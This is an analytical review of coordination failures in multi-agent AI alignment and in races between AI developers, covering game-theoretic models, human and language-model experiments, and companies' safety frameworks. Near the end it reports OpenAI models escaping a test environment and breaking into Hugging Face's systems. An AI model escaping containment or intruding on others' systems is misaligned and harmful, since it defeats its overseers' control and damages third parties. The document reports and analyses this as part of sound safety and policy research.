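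In Korinek and Balwit's ideal case, society has a complete ranking of outcomes and runs the AI itself, so social alignment becomes direct alignment with society as the operator. They think this is unattainable, partly because people disagree and no voting method reliably turns their rankings into a single consistent ranking. So they use a weaker test, which a system fails if it makes a choice that society generally agrees is worse than an alternative.

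The assurance game shows a limit of testing one system at a time. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but neither AI can bring it about alone. If Ben's AI defects, Ann's AI can either defect too, which gives each operator 2, or cooperate, which gives Ann 0 and Ben 3. Ann prefers the first outcome and Ben the second, so society has no agreed objection to Ann's AI defecting. Both systems can therefore pass the test while producing mutual defection, which everyone ranks below mutual cooperation.

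In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger classify delegation to AI by the number of people and systems involved. In *single/single* delegation, one person, or an institution united enough to count as one, relies on one system. In *multi/multi* delegation, many people rely on many systems. They found that technical safety research had concentrated on the single/single case, which they expect to be short-lived for any powerful system. They call this the *multiplicity thesis*. Outsiders will want a share of control, the system's creators may disagree about how to use it and will have reasons to sell copies, and other groups will try to reproduce it. If they are right, success at one-operator alignment will help create games with many delegates, since a system that reliably does what its operator wants is easier to sell.

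Critch and Krueger leave open whether people would cope with coordination failures if every AI served its operator perfectly. As grounds for optimism, they point out that governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. That case is reassuring only about problems that leave time to negotiate. They also cite a less encouraging case, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms together caused a sudden fall in the American stock market. They recommend working out technical methods for multi/multi delegation, in which many people delegate to many AI systems, before anyone urgently needs those methods.

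### The charge of solipsism

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the dominant approach to building AI is "solipsistic". By this they mean that developers assume that the environment does not depend on the system's policy, that it will be the same after release as in training, and that other agents are patterns to predict rather than parties who will respond. They use "cooperation" for the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so it can include competition.

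Their formal argument starts from the Markov decision process, in which action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with probability P(*s*′|*s*, *a*). People, institutions and other AI systems adapt once a developer releases a system with policy π, and the probabilities may change to P_π(*s*′|*s*, *a*). Trivedi and colleagues call this *endogenous non-stationarity*. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the difference between the policy's total reward under the old probabilities and its total reward under the new ones.

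A policy is *self-undermining* if changes that improve its results on past data worsen its results after release. Suppose a small adjustment would gain 3 if nobody reacted, but other agents react by 2 units and each unit reduces the system's gain by 2. The developer sees a gain of 3 in training but a loss of 1 in use. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever others' reactions are harmful and strong enough. The result depends heavily on the reactions being harmful. In an assurance game, an AI that becomes visibly more willing to cooperate gives others a reason to cooperate too, and their reaction adds to its gains.

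Another of their definitions, *equilibrium selection risk*, is closer to coordination failure. If releasing a system moves society from one equilibrium to another, the risk is the welfare at the old equilibrium minus the welfare at the new one. In the earlier worked example, a system that moved a group from the equilibrium at 0.8 to the one at 0.2 would have an equilibrium selection risk of 0.30 per person. Trivedi and colleagues are right that a perfectly aligned system could do this, since serving one operator faithfully does not limit how others respond. But the definition does not show how likely this is, and a system that moved the group from 0.2 to 0.8 would have a risk of −0.30.

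Their real-world examples include the flash crash, polarising recommendation systems and pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high. These are good evidence that interacting systems can do harm their designers did not intend, but weaker evidence of coordination failure. High prices, for instance, benefit the sellers who use the algorithms at their customers' expense.

Trivedi and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict everyone's reactions and plan around them by arguing that the others will be modelling the system too. Its model of their models of it has to stop somewhere, and at that point it again treats someone's behaviour as fixed.

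### Was alignment ever meant to solve this?

Alignment researchers can fairly reply that they never promised to prevent coordination failures. Korinek and Balwit quote Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers only the relationship between an AI and its operator, but much else depends on that relationship. If Ann's AI ignores her instructions, she cannot keep an agreement with Ben. In Sourbut and colleagues' simulations of small random games, principals did better as any of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capabilities. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) records a related objection, that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every harm.

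This reply is correct about Christiano's definition, but many people use "alignment" more loosely. Korinek and Balwit point out that other well-known definitions refer to "our" objectives or values without specifying who "we" are. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at others' expense. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) object that research often treats alignment as permanent once achieved, although agents keep changing as they interact.

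More faithful service can also make operators worse off. Suppose training has given Ann's and Ben's AIs a habit of cooperating, even when defecting would benefit their operators more. In the prisoner's dilemma, each operator then gets 4. If developers removed the habit to make the AIs serve their operators more faithfully, each operator would get 2. Keeping the habit means accepting that each AI is slightly misaligned with its own operator. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that society should impose some norms on AI systems directly, as well as on the people who run them. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that training alone can make such habits last, because other parties will look for ways to exploit them.

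No experiment has yet tested the substitution argument with agents that serve their operators perfectly. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less closely. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which also argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, concedes that none of the studies it cites establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The argument therefore rests on its logic, which is sound if the premises hold.

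### Would considerate operators be enough?

An AI that serves a considerate operator will take account of harm to others because its operator does. Korinek and Balwit say that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the social alignment problem. Altruism is a strong solution to the prisoner's dilemma but a surprisingly weak one to the assurance game.

Suppose Ann and Ben each value the other's payoff at some fraction of their own, and their AIs weigh the payoffs the same way. The table shows the effect on the two games.

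| Weight on the other's payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Below ¼ | Defecting is always best | Two equilibria |
| Between ¼ and ⅔ | Two equilibria | Two equilibria |
| Between ⅔ and 1 | Cooperating is always best | Two equilibria |

Operators who care about each other almost as much as about themselves will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If their concern is only moderate, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, and they may still both defect. In the original assurance game, even perfect altruists can both end up defecting. If Ben's AI defects, the total payoff is higher when Ann's AI defects too, so Ann's AI will defect if it cares equally about both operators.

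Altruism makes it easier to escape a bad equilibrium. To cooperate, an AI that weighs both operators equally needs to see only a one in six chance that the other will cooperate, compared with two in three for a selfish operator's AI. But when the AIs choose separately, concern for others cannot by itself guarantee a good outcome.

### One optimiser for everyone

A single aligned optimiser could avoid coordination failures altogether. Trivedi and colleagues discuss this proposal and associate it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Several AI systems can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, and each system adds to the work of oversight. One well-aligned system might be easier to make safe.

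They reply that the system would still operate among people, institutions and other algorithms, so it would lack the full control that the proof about lone optimisers requires. People could still settle in a bad equilibrium unless the system also controlled what they do.

An optimiser that meets every condition of the proof may still be very unfair. When Clara heavily favours Ann in the prisoner's dilemma, Ben is worse off than he would have been in the bad equilibrium. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who is wrong about what society wants, or does not notice when that changes, becomes a dictator. Trivedi and colleagues add that if a single system is slightly misaligned, there is no other system to check it.

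Before an optimiser could end coordination problems, people would also have to solve a very large one by agreeing on who controls it. Critch and Krueger expect this difficulty for any system powerful enough to protect the whole world from catastrophe. Because such a system could be misused, many countries would demand a share in running it, and if they could not agree, perhaps nobody would build it.

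A narrower form of control would also work in the prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Ben could each let a shared mediator choose for them in a single game. If both sign up, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that person. If Ben signs up, Ann gets 4 by joining and at most 2 by staying out. If he does not, she loses nothing by joining. This gets Ann and Ben everything that Clara could get them both, and because they can leave before the next game, nobody gains lasting power over them. They do need a mediator they trust, and the arrangement can harm outsiders, since two sellers could use it to keep prices high.

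### Can existing institutions handle it?

Societies already use laws, taxes, contracts and reputations to deal with coordination failures and externalities. Korinek and Balwit point out that many existing rules extend to AI systems through their operators. For example, the rule that forbids a civilian from killing someone also forbids them from programming a robot to do it.

The substitution argument supports this reply. If perfect delegates keep the bad equilibria of an unchanged game, they also respond as their operators would when the payoffs change. For example, an AI that manages an insured depositor's account has no more reason to join a run than she does. Similarly, a fine large enough to deter a selfish operator should also deter the operator's AI.

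Competition may also help, because customers and regulators can reject systems that cooperate badly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this kind of selection works when parties meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. They think AI systems often don't meet these conditions, because developers can retrain them and operators can act through intermediaries.

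Institutions are less reliable where they depend on human limits. Korinek and Balwit give the example of mass surveillance. It needed few legal restrictions when it took so much labour that governments reserved it for important targets. AI has made it cheap, so that protection has gone, even though no law was repealed. Trivedi and colleagues expect capable systems to find gaps in rules faster than regulators can close them. They also note that car makers had to build in seatbelts and crumple zones because the threat of lawsuits had not made cars safe enough. The large lobby that Diamond recommends to banks would not hide a surge of withdrawals from AI agents tracking the bank's payments.

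## Is the race between AI developers a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma?

AI developers may be in a bad equilibrium with one another before anyone uses their systems. Each may want to test them carefully but fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. Researchers disagree about which game this is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic situations for testing AI models, treats races for greater capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that, whatever its rival does, a developer does best by racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that the gains from racing may be overestimated and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Formal models show that the same race can be either game, or neither, depending on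 how large the risk is, who bears it and how quickly rivals can respond.

### An early model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A safe win by a rival is worth less than 1, and how much less depends on the enmity between the teams.

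Suppose two teams are equally capable and know it, and each values its own safe win at 1 and a safe win by the other at 0.5. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each is equally likely to win and has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 is sure to win, which raises its expected payoff to 0.79. Its rival can then cut to 0.78, and, as in the traveller's dilemma, the undercutting ends only at zero, where disaster is certain. If both had kept full safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.75.

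A team that is well ahead can be somewhat cautious without losing its lead. *Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about other teams also increases the danger, partly because a team with a rival close behind can see that it must cut safety to stay ahead. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model applies to any technology that gives the first developer most of the benefit and that teams can build faster by relaxing precautions.

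### One race, four games

The effect of risk is easier to see with only two strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race in which two firms each choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a firm forward one step, and unsafe development moves it one and a half. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The firm ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. In every round, each firm also earns 1 point if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

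A firm that wins or ties the race may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance is *p* if the firm was unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it was unsafe in only some. A firm that loses faces no setback.

Two firms that are always safe will tie, so each expects 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| Payoff to the firm in the row | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
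|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p*) × 121.6 | (1 − *p*) × 68 |

Both firms prefer mutual safety to mutual unsafe development if 59 > 68(1 − *p*) (*p* above about 0.132). Safety is the best response to a safe rival if 59 > 121.6(1 − *p*) (*p* above about 0.515), and to an unsafe rival if 5.4 > 68(1 − *p*) (*p* above about 0.921). The race can therefore be four different games, depending on *p*.

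| Maximum risk *p* | Unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival | What kind of game is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both firms are unsafe, and both prefer this to mutual safety |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 47.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 36.5 | 20.4 | Assurance game |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Safety is the only equilibrium |

Within the assurance range, the higher the risk, the less a firm needs to trust its rival. At *p* = 0.6, a firm should choose safety only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 40 per cent at *p* = 0.7 and 3 per cent at *p* = 0.9.

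Fines can also change the game. At *p* = 0.3, a firm gains about 26 points by developing unsafely when its rival is safe, and about 42 when its rival is unsafe. A fine of 30 points for unsafe development would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A fine of more than 42 points would make safety a firm's best choice whatever its rival does.

Suppose Clara owns both firms and adds up their payoffs. She gets 118 if both are safe. At *p* = 0.3 she gets 95.2 if both are unsafe and 90.5 if only one is, and at *p* = 0.7 she gets about 41 or 42 in either case. She therefore chooses safety at both values of *p*, although separate firms would face a prisoner's dilemma at 0.3 and an assurance game at 0.7. At *p* = 0.1 she makes both firms unsafe, because she then gets 122.4.

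That choice may be bad for everyone else, because the payoffs leave out harm to outsiders and owning both firms gives Clara no reason to count it. With both firms unsafe at *p* = 0.1, the average number of setbacks is 0.2. If each setback harmed outsiders by more than 22 points, their expected loss would exceed the 4.4 points she gains.

### Firms that copy their rivals

The assurance range depends on allowing firms only two strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han also consider firms that start with either a safe or an unsafe round and then copy their rival's previous move. Against a rival that is always safe, a firm that starts unsafe and then copies wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with *p* = 0.9, its chance of a setback is 10 per cent, so it expects about 99 points instead of 59.

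Once firms can use these strategies, it is therefore never an equilibrium for both to commit to always being safe regardless of what the other does. With a maximum risk of 10 or 60 per cent, both firms are always unsafe in every equilibrium that Fernández Domingos and Han find. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both firms to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps them both safe.

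At 60 per cent, letting firms respond to each other thus removes the good equilibrium, whereas in Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma it made cooperation possible. The effects differ because half a step is enough to win the whole prize in this race, so a firm can gain a great deal from one unsafe round before its rival reacts.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (*To regulate or not*, 2019) studied an earlier version of the race in a population where developers imitate strategies with high payoffs. If the final prize is far larger than any other payoff and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the level of risk. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and gives developers the highest payoff. Above 78 per cent, safe development spreads and gives them the highest payoff. In between, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would do better if they were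 all safe. Han and colleagues call this range the *dilemma zone* and recommend regulation there, but not at lower risks, where it would reduce the benefits of development.

The dilemma zone, where *p* is between 33 and 78 per cent, contains two different games. Per unit of time, two safe developers each get half the prize, while an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.5(1 − *p*) of it. Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium when *p* is at least two thirds. Within the zone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and an assurance game above it, so one remedy may not suit the whole zone.

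### Who bears the risk?

In the worked example, a setback harms only the firm that causes it. Suppose instead that a single disaster would ruin both firms, with probability *p* whether one or both are always unsafe. A safe firm with an unsafe rival expects a payoff of 5.4(1 − *p*), and would expect 68(1 − *p*) if it became unsafe too. The risk reduces both payoffs by the same proportion, so being unsafe is the best response to an unsafe rival unless disaster is certain. For any *p* above 0.515, the race is an assurance game, and safety is never the only equilibrium.

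This result assumes that one firm's restraint does not reduce the total risk. If each unsafe firm added its own chance of ruining both, a firm that became safe would remove part of the danger, and the threshold of 0.921 would then apply again.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared catastrophes do not deter racing. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other developer. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Leading is better by 70, and this advantage would be the same if each lost 10,000 in a disaster. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which developers would deploy despite an expected loss, and shows that this range grows as the loss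 from disaster increases.

The comparison assumes that somebody will deploy. If both developers could wait and get 0, neither would want to deploy alone and get −130. With these numbers, if the disaster costs more than 350, waiting is the best response to a rival that waits, but deploying first is still better than letting a rival do so, which makes this an assurance game.

Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar conclusion. In it, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes the situation before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side expects the other to continue. This reply defends the calculation for developers who are sure their rivals will not stop. But players in an assurance game are unsure whether their rivals would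 stop, so the argument assumes the answer to the most important question.

A larger potential disaster can even encourage racing if developers distrust each other's precautions. Suppose one developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70 per cent chance. Following now gives it an expected loss of 300, so its advantage from leading rises from 70 to 170. If both developers think this way, each has a stronger reason to go first, believing that this is safer for everyone.

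### Racing or pacing

Real developers can change speed as they learn what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or in institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits may arrive, at a rate called the *hazard*. Firms that *pace* keep level with the threshold and face no risk.

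A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's, where α > β. Suppose both firms start at the threshold, above which the hazard is a constant λ. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace, but they face the hazard. Both firms therefore prefer both pacing to both racing if λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can slow to the threshold's speed. Slowing lets it avoid the hazard until the rival catches up, but it loses (1 − *g*)α in growth, so it will keep racing if λ is less than (1 − *g*)α. A firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the risk, because the rival will go above the threshold anyway.

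With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives these results:

| Hazard λ | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

If λ is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.34 for racing. Firms that race under these conditions are in a coordination failure in the strict sense. When λ is below 0.5, they race because they both prefer to, although outsiders may not share that preference. Firms that start level on the threshold do not face a prisoner's dilemma, because pacing is an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to racing. Each can respond at once if the other speeds up, so neither can build a useful lead by cheating.

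Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. More patient firms may also find pacing easier, since the hazard can rise as a race continues. But firms already far above the threshold may be unable to sustain pacing. Safety would take so long to catch up, with the danger continuing in the meantime, that they prefer to keep racing.

Secrecy can turn the race back into something like a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that firms see each other's capabilities only after a fixed delay, when a new system goes into use. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. At that delay, a cheating firm's lead would make its profit about 36 per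 cent higher than in a level race. With a longer delay, both firms still prefer that both pace, but each would cheat if it expected the other to pace.

The delay matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below that range, no delay is short enough to make pacing an equilibrium, and above it, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the delay. Within the range, outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems could shorten the delay and make pacing possible.

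### What pushes labs to race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts. In its model, three identical labs each choose, once and for all, how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and labs that get there earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

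Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a racing lab would accept it. The answer is 8.3 per cent, made up as follows:

| Reason to resist a month's delay | Extra reduction in hazard required |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality: each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| Contest: delay gives rivals a better chance of the prize | 7.5% |

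If the labs chose a common speed to maximise their joint value, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction in risk of only 0.25 per cent, because one of them gets the prize in any case and together they bear all of the hazard in the model. They would take 69 months to complete the period, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 18 months and a 75 per cent chance when they race.

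These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The 7.5 per cent attributed to the contest is the value that makes labs in the model choose to spend that half. The model therefore shows that discounting and the externality alone could not explain such a fast race, but it does not measure how much real labs care about winning.

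The share of the danger that comes from the contest also depends on which incentive is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common speed would bring. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead of 75. The order matters because the two incentives reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard will take more risk for the same prize.

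One careful lab helps only a little in this model. If it adopts the speed that would be best for all three, its rivals reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, but a rule binding all three labs would reduce it by about four times as much. A voluntary agreement would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it.

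The labs in Gan's model thus face something close to a prisoner's dilemma, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can often sustain pacing. An important reason is that Gan's labs choose their research shares once and cannot react if a rival breaks the agreement. A government deciding whether to rely on voluntary restraint would need to know how dangerous the technology is and how quickly labs can detect and respond to a rival speeding up.

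Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common speed if they all published every capability finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each lab's research would affect the risk for all of them equally. In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete, and it would also help foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

### What people do in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play their two-firm race, with a prize worth £2. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players could see both firms' previous choices, progress and accumulated risk.

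Participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no significant difference. These results fit the theory poorly. At 90 per cent, a player limited to the two constant strategies should choose safety even with almost no trust in the other player, and when copying is allowed, the only equilibrium is safe.

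The risk level may not fully explain the higher figure at 10 per cent risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. Many participants seem to have tried to match their rival, as they would in an assurance game.

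The evidence about falling behind is less robust, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each additional step the participant was behind. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It reversed when the participant had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the associations do not establish what caused people's choices.

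### What language models do in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, each against copies of itself, and compared the first five rounds with the human results.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
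| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, was between the other two Gemini models. The averages omit much of the variation in behavior. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, whereas people varied widely at every level. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven while Claude Opus 5 produced only two.

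Instructions describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested for this. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano did not become steadily less safe with more competitors. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent.

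Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better. Still, a model can make a plausible series of moves without understanding the incentives, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI system would advise a real company in a race.

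### Can these games tell us about real firms?

The models are most useful for working out which facts would change a firm's best choice, such as who bears the risk and how soon rivals can see each other's progress, but they cannot supply those facts. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, which may differ between firms. Most of the models also assume identical firms that care only about their own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of wider losses to society. The experiments tested only private risks, with small stakes and anonymous players who could not talk. Companies, by contrast, can negotiate in public and must answer to employees, investors and governments.

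Disagreement about the risk can matter as much as its true size. In the two-strategy race, suppose one firm thinks *p* is 0.3, the other thinks it is 0.7, and each knows what the other thinks. The less worried firm will be unsafe whatever its rival does. The more worried firm would be safe only if it expected its rival to be safe, so it will be unsafe too. Yet by their own estimates, both firms would prefer mutual safety. Convincing the less worried firm that the risk is above 0.515 would make mutual safety an equilibrium without any change in the law.

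Firms may race in any of these games except the one where safety is the only equilibrium, so a race alone doesn't identify the game. A better test is whether a firm slows down when it has good reason to believe its rival has.

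## How do AI developers respond to one another in practice?

Some AI developers describe how they would respond to careful or careless rivals in their *safety frameworks*, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies with such a framework. A clause about competitors describes a rough reaction curve, but it binds the company only loosely because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

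### Anthropic's conditional promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", since the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

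Anthropic's policy separates commitments the company will keep regardless of what its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry. The commitments include its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

An appendix gives three scenarios in which Anthropic promises to respond to competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have doubled the speed of AI progress.

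| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
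| A competitor has a better precaution | Strong evidence that the precaution reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily delay |

The promises to match careful competitors and to copy better precautions are examples of strategic complementarity, because Anthropic becomes more careful when its rivals do. The promise about being in the lead is not an example, since it depends on how capable rivals are, regardless of how careful they are. It reflects the freedom that a team well ahead has in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

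Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the minimum-effort game, because a single careless close competitor releases Anthropic from it. If there were five close competitors, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being careful, there would be only a 59 per cent chance that the promise applied.

Anthropic makes no firm promise to pause in the case that worries people most, in which a close rival is careless. It would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, it must publish its reasoning about competitors and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

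If two developers both promised to match careful competitors, they could both be careful or both be careless, and each would be keeping its word either way. This is an assurance game, so the outcome depends heavily on where the companies start. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic's commitments were always conditional, because a footnote in the older versions allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken under that condition, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

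Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk while the company carries on will attract less attention. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that the company would break. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. They worry more about imitation by other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Some may now weaken their own commitments without publishing the extra risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic added.

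### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clause on competitors provides only for relaxing its requirements, which it may do if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

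The promise to remain more protective than rivals is useful because it rules out the undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. A company that kept it could still lower its safety standards most of the way to a careless rival's level, but it would never go below them.

The test of overall risk is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose one careless system creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and four other companies would each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk to 14 per cent. Williams and Freund make a similar point about Anthropic's old footnote, which gave the company a reason to argue that its own contribution was small even when it was not.

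OpenAI may change the clause. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August it announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a new model as critically capable at hacking. OpenAI adopted new monitoring without waiting for its rivals, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20 per cent.

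Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a "collective-action problem" because one developer's protections are worth much less to society if others do not adopt them. A thief who wants a powerful model needs to steal only one, so protecting one model does little good if an equally capable one is left unguarded. Developers' protections are therefore complements in their value to society. Whether they are also complements in a company's own interest depends on how much the company cares about that value, since it has trade secrets to protect in any case.

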